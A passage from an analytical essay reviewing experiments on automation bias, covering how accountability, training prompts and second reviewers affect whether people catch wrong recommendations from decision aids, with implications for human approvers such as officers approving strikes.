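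If a check catches only half of the errors and the prompts are 94% accurate, checking is worthwhile only when *L* is at least about 33 times *c*. A person who opens a reading but takes nothing in spends the effort of checking and gets no protection, which is worse than checking properly or not checking at all.

Raja Parasuraman and Manzey replied to Moray in a 2010 review that the Berlin experiments had supplied the missing standard, because the researchers had worked out which readings each diagnosis required and measured how many of them people opened. By that standard, some participants did check too little. In the first 2012 experiment, students with the aid opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was still reliable (97.6% for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest). Over time they opened fewer readings that were useful but not necessary, and about as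 many necessary ones as before. Manzey and colleagues accept that this was an efficient way to save effort.

The reply answers only part of the objection. The Berlin standard specifies what a full check involves, but not whether it is worth the effort. The students, however, had been told to check each diagnosis. Many approvers are in the same position, because their organisation has already decided that checking is worthwhile and has given them the job. An approver who privately decides otherwise removes a safeguard others rely on.

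### The cost of disagreeing

Rejecting a recommendation can also take effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. They could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. Some participants also had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the others.

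If correcting an error takes effort *k*, finding one saves only *L* − *k*, and at 94% accuracy a check is worthwhile only if *L* exceeds about 17*c* + *k*. People may therefore look less carefully when finding an error would create work for them. They may also notice an error and accept the answer anyway because correcting it is a nuisance, in which case they have neither missed the evidence nor trusted the machine too much. An approval screen could create the same problem if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation.

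The researchers also offered some participants a bonus for high accuracy, which made no meaningful difference. If people were simply weighing effort against reward, a bonus should have made them more careful, although this one may have been too small to matter.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not just flagging everything. People who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. In Skitka's flight simulation, students who believed that the aid improved their accuracy also made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.59. But she asked about this belief after the flights, so students who had noticed the aid's mistakes might have lowered their opinion of it. The 2026 survey took place a week before the task, which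 rules out that explanation, but the result doesn't show that making people more sceptical would make them more careful.

### How unchecked approval becomes a habit

An approver who accepts a correct recommendation without checking it gets the same result as one who checks, with less effort. Skipping the check is therefore rewarded as long as the aid is right, and psychologists call the resulting habit learned carelessness. If an aid is right 99% of the time, someone who approves 100 recommendations unchecked has about a 37% chance of meeting no errors, and someone who does approve a wrong one may never find out.

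In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid failed at the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. In the longer sessions, of about two hours, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and the others opened 92.0%. The students' trust in the aid gradually recovered after the early failure, but they kept checking its diagnoses.

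So one visible failure made students more careful, but the experiment does not show that a long run of correct diagnoses made them careless. If it had, more students should have erred after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, 6 of 22 erred after 5 and 3 of 22 after 20. These numbers are too small to show that the longer run made students more careful. A habit that takes months to form at work might not appear within two hours.

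In the greenhouse gas experiment, whether the AI's figures for the first three tables were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to later performance. The contrast with AutoCAMS may depend on whether people discover the failure. There, the warning light stays red after a wrong repair order. A participant who overlooks a wrong figure in a table has no reason to become more careful unless someone points it out.

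### Which of these errors could accountability reduce?

Accountability seems most likely to help approvers who don't look at the evidence. Someone who expects to explain a decision has more to lose from a wrong approval, and will find it hard to explain the decision well without having looked. Accountability may also make approvers less likely to feel that the machine has taken over responsibility for checking.

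For people who look without taking anything in, the effect of accountability probably depends on what they expect to have to explain. If they must show only that they opened the right readings, they can click through them as inattentively as before, but having to report what the readings showed gives them a reason to pay attention. The Berlin students did not have to report this until after they had made their decision.

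Accountability could make discounting rarer or more common. An approver has a reason to take the gauges seriously if her superiors would ask why she ignored them. If her superiors would instead ask why she overruled the computer, following it is safer for her, as it is for the physicians who use NarxCare.

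## Does having to justify one's decisions reduce these errors?

After the flight simulation in which students followed 65% of the wrong recommendations, Skitka asked them whether the aid had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. Students who agreed more strongly had made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). Because she asked afterwards, some of them may have been excusing errors they had noticed. But if people check less because an aid makes them feel less responsible for the job, holding them accountable for it should reduce errors.

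Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). They had 181 non-pilots fly five flights on W/PANES, the simulation from the earlier experiment, with a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants could cross-check the aid's messages on a second monitor, and the researchers measured how often they did.

The researchers told the non-accountable group that nobody would record their performance. The other four groups each expected to answer for a different measure: overall performance, response accuracy, response speed, or tracking (using the joystick to stay on a moving target).

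People who had to answer for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors and cross-checked more often. Those who had to answer for speed or tracking cross-checked less than the group that was not held accountable.

If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 36 people. Two groups of that size must differ by nearly half a standard deviation for the difference to be statistically significant. In a related experiment of Skitka's with 144 students, the standard deviation was 1.88 commission errors out of a possible six. If these participants varied about as much, a significant difference would be at least 0.9 errors out of six. That is big enough to matter, although small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

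RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary on working with AI, says that holding people accountable for overall performance or accuracy lowered automation bias. Holding staff accountable for how many cases they clear per hour could instead lead them to check less.

### Why accountability for speed made checking rarer

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how the expected loss from skipping it, (1 − *r*)*L*, compares with its cost, *c*. Accountability changes both sides of this comparison. If people must answer for errors, each error costs them an extra amount *A*. If they must answer for delay, each check costs them an extra amount *D*. A check is then worth making, from the approver's own point of view, when

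(1 − *r*)(*L* + *A*) > *c* + *D*.

Suppose the aid is right 94% of the time, a check takes 1 unit of effort, and the approver loses 10 units for each error. Checking prevents an expected loss of only 0.6 units, which is less than the effort it takes. If having to answer for errors adds another 10 units to the loss from each one, the expected loss rises to 1.2 and checking becomes worthwhile. But if the approver must also answer for delay, and this adds 1 unit to the burden of each check, the total burden is 2 units and skipping the check is again the better choice.

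Accountability for tracking works in the same way, because looking at a second monitor means looking away from the moving target. Participants may not have weighed this deliberately. They may have just paid attention to whatever the researchers had told them mattered, which would produce the same pattern.

Most jobs impose several of these demands at once. An officer who must answer for wrongful strikes may also have to answer for targets that escaped while she was checking. Telling her that she is accountable for her decisions does not settle which she should worry about more, so she will probably judge by what her superiors have complained about in the past.

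### Was it accountability, or just effort?

The non-accountable group is an unusual baseline because most approvers know that the software keeps a log. People who believe nobody is recording their performance have little reason to try hard, so some of the apparent benefit of accountability could be the ordinary effort people make when their work counts.

Greater overall effort can't explain the whole result, though. The groups held accountable for speed and tracking also had reason to think their work counted, yet they cross-checked less than people who thought nobody was recording anything.

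Goal-setting is harder to rule out. Each accountable group learned which part of the task mattered, and people who hear that accuracy matters may check more even if nobody will ask them about it later. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need one group that is asked to be accurate but never has to justify anything, and another that must justify its decisions without hearing which goal has priority. The group accountable for overall performance comes closest to the second, since its goal covered the whole task. Its improvement is therefore the best sign that accountability had an effect by itself, but the people it was compared with thought that nobody was recording them.

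Pressure can improve decisions even when nobody has to explain them. In an experiment described in *Raising the Stakes* (2024), performance pressure improved the decisions people made with AI advice in a task with no serious consequences. But the accuracy bonus in the experiment on greenhouse gas reports made no meaningful difference. Higher stakes seem to help sometimes, and it isn't clear under what conditions.

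### When accountability improves thinking

The psychologist Philip Tetlock developed much of the theory behind these experiments. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of an essay he published in 1985, one of his central assumptions is that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. Accountability therefore does not necessarily make people think harder, since they may just agree with their audience if that is the easiest way to win approval.

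*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University (Wilkins, 2019), summarises several of Tetlock's experiments on accountability. In one from 1983, people who expected to justify their judgement gave less weight to the first information they received. But people who learned this only after reading the evidence relied on their first impressions as much as people who were not accountable. The experiment is relevant to approvers because a machine's recommendation is often the first thing they see.

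In another 1983 experiment, Tetlock asked people for their opinions on controversial political questions. Those who expected to justify their opinions to someone whose views they knew shifted towards that person's views. Those who expected to justify them to someone whose views they didn't know thought about the questions in a more complex way, presumably because they had to prepare for objections from any side.

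Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know what the audience thinks. People should also expect to be asked how they reached the decision rather than whether they reached a particular result. It also helps if the audience wants accuracy, is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

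The timing condition means that an inquiry into a bad approval comes too late to improve that approval. The inquiry can also make later approvals worse. An officer who has already approved several targets from the same source, and then learns that she must defend those approvals, has a reason to keep treating the source as reliable, because rejecting its next recommendation might look like an admission that she should have rejected the earlier ones.

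The audience's views are much harder to conceal at work than in a laboratory. Wilkins points out that people usually know whom they answer to. An approver's superiors may have bought the software and praised it in public, so she has a fair idea of how they want her to treat its recommendations.

Suppose an approver has seen that the evidence contradicts the machine and thinks there is a probability *m* that the machine is right anyway. If she follows it and it is wrong, she receives an amount of blame *F*. If she overrules it and it was right, she receives an amount *O*. She expects less blame from following the machine whenever

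*m* > *F* / (*F* + *O*).

If following a wrong machine and overruling a correct one bring equal blame, an approver should follow the machine only when it is more likely right than wrong. If overruling a correct machine brings five times as much blame, she protects herself by following it whenever its chance of being right, *m*, exceeds about 17%. In Skitka's engine scenario, a computer with 50% accuracy that disagreed with gauges of 80% accuracy had a 20% chance of being right. An approver who cared only about blame would follow it if overruling it wrongly brought five times the blame.

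Approvers may also be blamed more for following a wrong recommendation than for overruling a correct one. If the blame is five times as great, an approver who wants to minimise it should overrule the machine unless she is at least 83% sure it is right. She would make few commission errors but would also reject many sound recommendations. This would look like a success in an experiment that measured only commission errors.

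*Do the Right Thing* (1999) provides evidence of conformity among professionals. Account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to.

In an interview with Julie Beck of The Atlantic, Tetlock said that accountability virtually always influences decisions, but not always for the better. He described it as a matter of who answers to whom, for what and under what ground rules. *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a volume from the US National Academies, applies the same idea to intelligence analysts. The people they answer to may or may not be senior to them, may be known to tolerate dissent or to dislike it, and may care about the reasoning or only about whether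 the conclusion was correct. A rule that an officer "is accountable" for approving strikes does not specify any of these things about the officer's audience.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Outcome accountability gives approvers little incentive to check a machine that is usually right. If the machine is right 94% of the time, an approver who never checks will get good results 94% of the time, and in those cases a superior who looks only at results cannot tell her from a careful colleague. Outcome accountability can also punish a careful approver. If a common-cause error has corrupted both the recommendation and the evidence she checks it against, she will approve a wrong target even though she did everything right.

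Process accountability avoids both problems, because a superior who asks what the approver looked at can fault an unchecked approval even if it turned out well. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how organisations evaluate employees, reviews psychological experiments that emphasise its benefits and also points out blind spots in that research.

However, people can follow a process without thinking, like the Berlin students who opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. A superior would therefore have to ask why the readings supported the decision, not just whether the approver had opened them.

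The 2000 experiment did not compare the two kinds of accountability, because no group had to answer specifically for cross-checking. The accuracy group had to answer for a result, and still cross-checked more. This suggests that outcome accountability can prompt checking when people have a reliable source and can easily see that using it will improve the result. The participants may also have expected to have to describe their method when justifying their accuracy, in which case they were preparing to answer for both the method and the result.

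A process standard can also be easier to meet when the machine supplies the reasons. *Raising the Stakes* reports that AI explanations increased overreliance on the AI's advice. Nobody in that experiment had to justify a decision to a superior, but an approver who does could repeat the machine's explanation as her own. To find out whether she checked anything independently, her superior would have to ask about evidence the explanation left out.

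### Friends, enemies and an unreliable aid

Later researchers have tested the effect of accountability with other decision aids. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat identification task, in which errors can mean firing on one's own side or failing to recognise an enemy. The aid was right 80% of the time for some students and 60% for others. The researchers made only some of the students accountable.

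Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. Shah and Bliss conclude that accountability may reduce the harm done by unreliable automation.

If the researchers divided the students evenly, each combination of reliability and accountability had only 13 people. A comparison between two groups of 13 would miss even a large difference (0.8 standard deviations) about half the time. So the reliability of the aid may have affected the accountable students without showing up in the results.

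The result also has more than one possible explanation. Accountable students may have checked the aid's advice against the picture, or they may have ignored the aid and judged the picture themselves. If the choice was only between friend and enemy, an aid with 60% accuracy was only slightly better than chance, and students would have lost little by ignoring it. Ignoring an aid that is right 99% of the time would be a much worse strategy, so the benefit of accountability might not carry over to more accurate aids.

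### Sharing work with a computer partner

In Wilkins's study, participants ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes while a computer agent ran another. They treated patients by assigning doctors, nurses and surgeons to rooms, and could lend staff to the agent, which tended to lend staff back to those who had been generous. This was a different kind of work, since nobody had to approve a recommendation. The analysis covered 40 people.

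Half of the participants read during training that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The researcher told the other half that a hard-drive failure prevented him from collecting data, and left an unplugged drive in view to make this believable. He posed as an assistant who knew little about the study, to see whether accountability would work without an authority figure in the room.

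| Average per person | Accountable | Not accountable | Difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 | Yes |
| Patients the agent treated | 57.95 | 53.2 | Yes |
| Patients the participant treated | 79.6 | 82.6 | Yes |
| Patients treated altogether | 137.55 | 135.8 | No |

Accountable participants lent about 50% more staff. Their partner's hospital treated nearly five more patients, while their own treated three fewer. Together the two hospitals treated 1.75 more patients, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about two to a gain of about five. Accountability clearly changed how much staff people lent, but there is no good evidence that it increased the total number of patients treated.

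Wilkins interprets the lending as greater engagement with the whole system. It could also be an attempt to look cooperative in the coming interview. People who expect to explain their strategy to a stranger may find generosity easier to defend than selfishness, whether or not it saves more patients. This would fit Tetlock's assumption that people seek the approval of those they answer to.

The experiment also shows how hard felt accountability is to measure. Wilkins asked participants to rate how prepared they were to justify their decisions, on a scale from one to seven. The accountable group averaged 5.55 and the other group 5.95, which was not a significant difference. But someone who takes an interview seriously may feel less prepared for it than someone who expects none, so the question probably measured confidence more than accountability. The two groups' ratings of workload, including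 mental demand and effort, also did not differ significantly.

León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, describe the same kind of task, also with 40 people, so the paper is probably a fuller report of the same experiment rather than a replication. They add that the accountable participants took more time, which is consistent with more careful thought, but an organisation in a hurry might not accept the delay.

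### Telling people that they are responsible

Organisations often remind staff that the final decision is theirs, which is a weaker form of accountability than telling them they will have to explain it. A 2023 hiring experiment tested such a reminder. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that the researchers randomly divided 93 participants into groups and gave them all a computerised dashboard of information about job candidates, including a calculated suitability score.

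Some participants received only general information, some read that the system could make errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision. Those who had read about errors checked the dashboard's information more thoroughly but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, those who had read about their responsibility did not.

The experiment gave each kind of information to about 31 people, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that putting a sentence such as "you are responsible for this decision" on an approval screen will reduce errors much. Such a sentence doesn't identify an audience or require an explanation, so it lacks most of what Lerner and Tetlock consider important. The warning about errors gave participants a more practical reason to check, since it described what could go wrong.

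### Accountability for an AI's mistakes

In the more recent *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla compare how managers use AI advice in decisions about running a business and in decisions about what to report to outsiders, for which managers are more accountable. They argue that the benefits of accountability may be limited, because managers who anticipate what a third party would prefer can make worse decisions.

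An experiment at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, began in October 2025 and is due to run until December 2027. Participants predict the demand for a product from two numbers, with or without an AI tool. The researchers separately vary how much reason participants have to trust the tool and whether they are accountable for its errors. This should show whether accountability changes how much people rely on advice when their trust in it stays the same, which the 2000 experiment could not show.

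A forecaster can move part of the way towards the AI's number, while an approver has to accept or reject the recommendation. If accountability makes people give AI advice 10% less weight, forecasts will shift slightly, but an approver who was already fairly sure that the AI was right will still approve.

Professional experience may also matter. The 2000 experiment tested non-pilots, but in Mosier and colleagues' 1998 study of airline pilots, imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance.

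## Why did the accountability instruction fail with airline pilots?

Mosier and colleagues found that imposed accountability made no significant difference to the airline pilots' performance. They then reanalysed the data and found that some pilots had reported an internalised sense of accountability for their performance and for how they worked with the automation. These pilots were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and less likely to make errors, than those who did not report it.

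Felt accountability therefore appeared to reduce automation bias, while imposed accountability did not appear to. However, the study only weakly supports the conclusion that accountability reduces this bias if people internalize it.

### Which errors did the feeling go with?

Every pilot, including those who felt accountable, shut down an engine in response to the false fire message, so differences in felt accountability can't explain who made that error. The fire message was the study's test of commission errors, so the pilots who felt accountable must have made fewer omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of the study in their 2010 review supports this inference.

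Omission and commission errors need different defences. Pilots avoid omission errors by scanning the instruments without being prompted, and feeling accountable could plausibly help them keep doing so through a dull flight. A commission error starts with a message that requires a response. A pilot could scan diligently from Los Angeles to San Francisco and still wrongly shut down an engine within seconds of a fire warning. Approvers mostly face commission errors, so we can infer little about their most likely mistake from the result for felt accountability.

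A test with a single fire message could also have missed a small effect of the instruction. Suppose 13 pilots expected to account for their decisions, and this expectation gave each of them a one in ten chance of leaving the engine running. There would still be about a one in four chance that all 13 shut it down.

What the pilots felt accountable for may matter too. They felt accountable for how they used the automation, which is partly process accountability. Hall and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Brtek and Motowidlo in which people who had to justify their process made more valid judgements than people who had to answer for outcomes, and greater attentiveness fully explained the difference. More attentive pilots would probably miss fewer silent failures. But Hall and colleagues also cite a 2011 study in which outcome accountability produced better decisions when people had to judge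 how several factors combined.

### Do careful pilots simply report feeling accountable?

A careful pilot may check the automation often and also report feeling accountable, without the feeling causing the checking. Suppose half of all pilots are careful, and that they check the automation 80% of the time and 75% of them report feeling accountable. The other pilots check it 40% of the time, and 25% of them report feeling accountable. Pilots who report the feeling would then check 70% of the time and the rest 50%, even though the feeling has no effect on checking.

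Personality may not fully replace felt accountability as an explanation, though. Hall and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Frink and Ferris in which more conscientious people performed better than others only when they were accountable. If the same is true of pilots, conscientiousness improves their performance only when they feel some accountability, and the correlation could reflect both personality and felt accountability.

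Experience could also produce the correlation. In the 1998 study, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. If newer pilots also feel more closely watched because they trained more recently, experience might partly explain why pilots who felt more accountable made fewer errors.

The pilots' use of the automation could also have shaped their reported sense of accountability, rather than the other way around. They probably described that sense after flying, since their descriptions covered how they had used the automation. A pilot who remembered checking everything might find it easier to say she had felt accountable than one who had noticed her own lapses. Memory was also unreliable in this study, as many of the pilots remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

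The link is also weaker evidence because the researchers found it after the main comparison had failed. If someone tests ten unrelated questionnaire answers against performance, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Felt accountability is less suspicious than most such findings, because it is the natural thing to examine when an accountability manipulation has no effect. It also went with both more checking and fewer errors, but these are not independent confirmations, since pilots avoid the errors by checking.

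A better test would measure felt accountability before the flight and then record what each pilot looked at. Temperament could still explain any link between the two, so the test would also need a way to change how accountable pilots feel, which the instruction was meant to do.

### What could explain the null result?

An accountability instruction reduces errors only if it makes people feel more accountable, that feeling makes them check more, and the checks reveal the errors. The instruction could have failed at any of these steps. It could also have had a small effect that the study was too small to detect.

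Perhaps pilots already feel accountable. Their airline and a regulator oversee them, a recorder runs in the cockpit, and their own lives depend on the flight. Airlines also test pilots in simulators, so pilots in a simulator may expect to be judged whatever a researcher tells them. The comparison group in the student experiment had no reason to expect this.

This explanation is incomplete, because some of the pilots did not report feeling accountable, and the instruction could have changed that. But there may have been too few of them for a real effect to show. Suppose that 60% of pilots feel accountable without any instruction, that the instruction leads half of the rest to feel accountable, and that feeling accountable reduces a pilot's chance of missing a problem from 50% to 20%. Pilots who received the instruction would miss the problem 26% of the time and the others 32%. With one such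 problem per pilot, researchers would need nearly 900 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The gap between pilots who felt accountable and those who did not would be 30 percentage points, which is far easier to detect. The pattern that Mosier and colleagues report could therefore arise if felt accountability reduces errors and most pilots already have it, or if the feeling has no effect and careful pilots tend to report it.

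Even if the instruction had a larger effect, the pilot study may have been too small to detect it. Airline pilots are expensive to recruit, and simulator studies are usually small. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, for example, had 27 pilots. A study of that size with two equal groups would detect an effect of half a standard deviation only about a quarter of the time. The student experiment had 181 participants, so the instruction could have worked about equally well on students and pilots but produced a significant result only with the students.

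The average could also hide effects in opposite directions. *Do the Right Thing*, the 1999 experiment with advertising staff, found something like this. According to Hall and colleagues, accountability led account and research staff to give research more weight in their predictions, and creative staff to give it less. Each group apparently moved towards what its own profession respects. Some pilots who expect to be questioned might check more, while others might follow the alerting system more faithfully because that seems easier to defend. If the two effects were about equal, the average would hardly change.

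### Who was asking?

Airline pilots may feel little pressure to justify themselves to a NASA researcher, because the researcher cannot promote them or take away their licences. In a 1974 experiment that Hall and colleagues cite, people put more effort into explaining their performance to superiors than to peers. In another experiment, from 2007, people rating someone's performance were more accurate when they answered to an audience of higher or mixed status, and inflated their ratings when the audience had lower status.

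Wilkins points out that in earlier accountability experiments the researcher was present and posed as an authority figure, and that people comply more readily with authority. An undergraduate earning course credit may well see a university researcher as an authority, but a captain with thousands of flying hours might think the researcher knows less about flying than she does. Under Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, the audience should be well informed and have a legitimate reason to ask, which suggests that the captain's view of the researcher would weaken the effect of accountability.

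Professionals can respond to imposed accountability. The advertising staff did, and so did the white sales managers in a 2004 field experiment by Ford and others, which Hall and colleagues summarise. The managers read similar résumés from applicants described as either African-American or white. Those who were not accountable were more likely to recommend hiring the white applicant, whereas accountable managers tended to rate Black applicants more positively. But managers know that others will condemn racial bias in hiring, so they could easily guess what a critic would object to. Pilots who shut down an engine after a fire warning may not have expected any criticism.

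The small sample and the weak audience seem enough to explain the null result without supposing that accountability cannot influence pilots, though the experiment did not separate these explanations. A study could test how much the audience matters by telling some pilots that their airline's chief pilot would review the flight and others that a researcher would.

### Did an earlier paper find that it worked?

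The 1996 conference paper by Burdick and colleagues seems at first to contradict the null result. It describes studies that used accountability to reduce automation bias in two sample populations. People who "perceived themselves as accountable" for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show the bias in a simulated cockpit.

The two populations were probably students and pilots, because the paper's four authors also wrote the 1998 pilot study and three of them wrote the student experiment published in 2000. Accuracy and overall performance are also the two kinds of accountability that helped in the student experiment. The conference paper therefore looks like an early report of the same research. If it is, counting it as a third result in favour of accountability would be a mistake.

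Its wording fits this reading because it covers both students who believe a researcher's instruction that they are accountable and pilots who already felt accountable before the study. The wording does not mean that telling pilots they were accountable reduced their errors. The same researchers reported two years later that the instruction had not done so.

### Where does felt accountability come from?

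Gelfand (2004) notes that people at work answer to standards and audiences at several levels, from the self and a single colleague to the group and the organisation. A pilot may care most about her own standards or her co-pilot's opinion, and an announcement from management doesn't change either of them.

People also respond to more than formal rules. Hall and colleagues describe a 1998 theory by Frink and Klimoski in which people learn what they are answerable for from the expectations of supervisors and peers, from group norms and from the history of their relationships at work. Suppose two units have their officers sign the same statement of responsibility for approving strikes. In one, the commander regularly picks a few approvals, including some that turned out well, and asks the officers what they checked. In the other, only officers who took too long have ever had to explain themselves.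 Officers in the second unit have good reason to think they are answerable for speed, despite the statement they signed.

Workplace research offers some support for this. In a 2014 study by Mero, Guidice and Werner, closer monitoring by managers made employees feel more accountable for the monitored work. A 2005 field study linked felt accountability to good relations with one's supervisor and a climate in which employees receive feedback. Hall and others found in 2003 that people who considered themselves competent felt more accountable, while those who saw pay and promotion as political felt less so. The last result makes sense if accountability depends on expecting consequences, because an employee who thinks promotion depends on favouritism has less reason to expect a reward for good work.

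This evidence is also limited. Hall and colleagues write that many field studies used measures that miss parts of accountability, and that much of the remaining knowledge comes from laboratories, where people have no shared past. They found no study that directly tested whether features such as the audience or the importance of the outcome make people feel accountable. None of the workplace studies involved people approving a machine's recommendations, so they are better evidence of how felt accountability arises than of whether it would prevent a wrong approval.

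Feeling more accountable is not always better. Several studies in the review link accountability to tension, and some link it to emotional exhaustion or avoiding decisions. In a 2006 study, autonomy at work neutralised the effect on tension. An approver with a few seconds for each target has very little autonomy, and so might bear the strain of being accountable without being able to do much about the risk.

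Accountability to an employer can also make it harder to learn from a mistake. Hall and colleagues cite research by Morris and Moore (2000), who studied novice pilots in simulators and reports of real dangerous incidents. Pilots learn from a close call by thinking about what they could have done differently, and pilots who were accountable to their organisation did less of this. A pilot who expects her superiors to read her account of an incident has a reason to look for causes other than herself. An officer who nearly approved a strike on a clinic could react similarly, and her unit might then never find out that it had almost hit the clinic.

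### What would telling approvers that they are responsible achieve?

Telling an approver that she is responsible for each approval is useful if she had assumed that the software's developers or the intelligence staff were doing the checking. But the pilot study gives no reason to think that being told this would make an experienced approver, who already knows the job is hers, check more. The study does not rule out a modest benefit, particularly if the statement comes from someone whose judgement matters to the approver and who is known to follow it up. The evidence from professionals on commission errors is even thinner, because the study included only one wrong prompt, which misled all the pilots, including those who felt accountable. An organisation that relies on the statement as a safeguard would therefore need to test it, for example by inserting known wrong recommendations into training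 exercises and counting how many its approvers reject.

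## Does a second person or another layer of review catch the error?

An organisation that doubts its approvers can add a second one, since two people seem unlikely to both overlook evidence in plain view. Skitka tested this with 144 students on W/PANES, the flight simulation from her earlier experiment. Forty-eight flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Over four flights, the decision aid made six wrong recommendations and failed to announce six events.

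In each pair, the student acting as pilot did the joystick tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The researchers told both students they were responsible for monitoring.

Skitka tested two other safeguards at the same time. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation. Each participant was also told either that they could check the recommendations, that they must, or that they must because people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids.

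On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations, or 54%. The instructions made a significant difference, but neither a partner nor the word "Verify" did.

| Instructions | Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the journal version of the study, also reports that teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A conference abstract reports the reverse, that the training reduced omission errors. This is almost certainly a mistake in the abstract, because the averages in the NASA report are counts of commission errors and the journal article agrees with them.

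The training worked, but it is less clear which part of it was responsible, because the students who learned about the errors had also been ordered to check. If 32 pairs or individuals received each version, the spread of scores Skitka reports makes the gap between the first and third rows unlikely to be chance, but a gap as large as the one between the second and third rows would arise by chance about one time in seven. Skitka nevertheless describes that smaller gap as significant, and her test statistic for the instructions (F = 12.80) is more than three times what the averages and spreads imply. Explaining the errors may therefore have added a lot to the effect of the order, or only a little. Students who received both still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations.

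### Did professional crews do better?

*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier et al., 2001) reports a companion study of 48 airline pilots. The bias persisted in two-person crews, and neither the training nor the prompt to verify had a detectable effect. Pilots' performance depended mostly on how they had done on a control leg of the flight and how important the event was. Crews also remembered signs of fire that had not been present, even though both pilots were in front of the same panel.

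The pilot study can't show how much a second pilot helps because, as Skitka notes, it had no equivalent group of pilots flying alone. The comparison with solo pilots therefore relies on earlier experiments. The study is also only weak evidence that the training doesn't work. If all 48 pilots flew in pairs, there were only 24 crews. Even with those crews split into just two groups, the researchers would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the one seen in the students.

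### How much should a second check save?

Suppose two reviewers check independently, each accepts a wrong recommendation with probability *p*, and either can veto it. The recommendation gets through only if both accept it, which has probability *p*². With the students' figure of 0.54, that is 0.29, so a pair would follow about 1.75 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.25 for one student alone.

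With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, Skitka's study would almost certainly have detected a reduction in errors that large. It would have missed a reduction of half an error about three-quarters of the time. The result rules out the full benefit of independent checks, but not a small one.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If the two reviewers' mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, the probability that both accept is

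*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each reviewer errs with probability 0.54, the chance that both err is 0.29 when their errors are independent and 0.42 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer errs whenever the first does and so catches none of the first's errors. Two students at one screen saw the same flashing prompt at the same moment and had the same displays to check it against, so if one was inclined to follow a wrong recommendation, the other probably was too.

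The co-pilot also had no veto, although the calculation assumes one. To stop an error, the co-pilot had to notice it, speak up before the pilot pressed the button, and persuade the pilot. Suppose the co-pilot noticed 46% of the errors, spoke up in time for about 70% of those, and then persuaded the pilot 70% of the time. The pair would still follow 42% of the wrong recommendations, and the study would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting that improvement. The multiplication problems would also have made errors harder to notice. Skitka's study is therefore a fair test of a busy colleague in the next seat, but not of a second approver whose agreement the procedure requires.

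Giving a second reviewer a veto also leads to more wrong rejections. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct recommendations, two independent reviewers will reject nearly 10% of them.

### Why people check less when someone else is checking

Social loafing would raise *p* for each person, even if their mistakes were unrelated. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. But she did not measure how often the students in her own study looked at the gauges, so we can't tell from her results whether they loafed.

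*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured checking in an experiment where 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant, and supervised an automated system that displayed a diagnosis and a planned action for each of 144 cases. To check a case, a participant had to click on two readings. If the participant did nothing for five seconds, the next case replaced it, so doing nothing amounted to approval.

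Some participants worked alone. Others had a partner who supervised the same cases from behind a partition. These participants knew that the researchers would evaluate only the pair's joint result on the supervision task.

| | Cases fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| Each person in a pair | 84.6 | 59% |
| At least one person in a pair | 125.0 | 87% |

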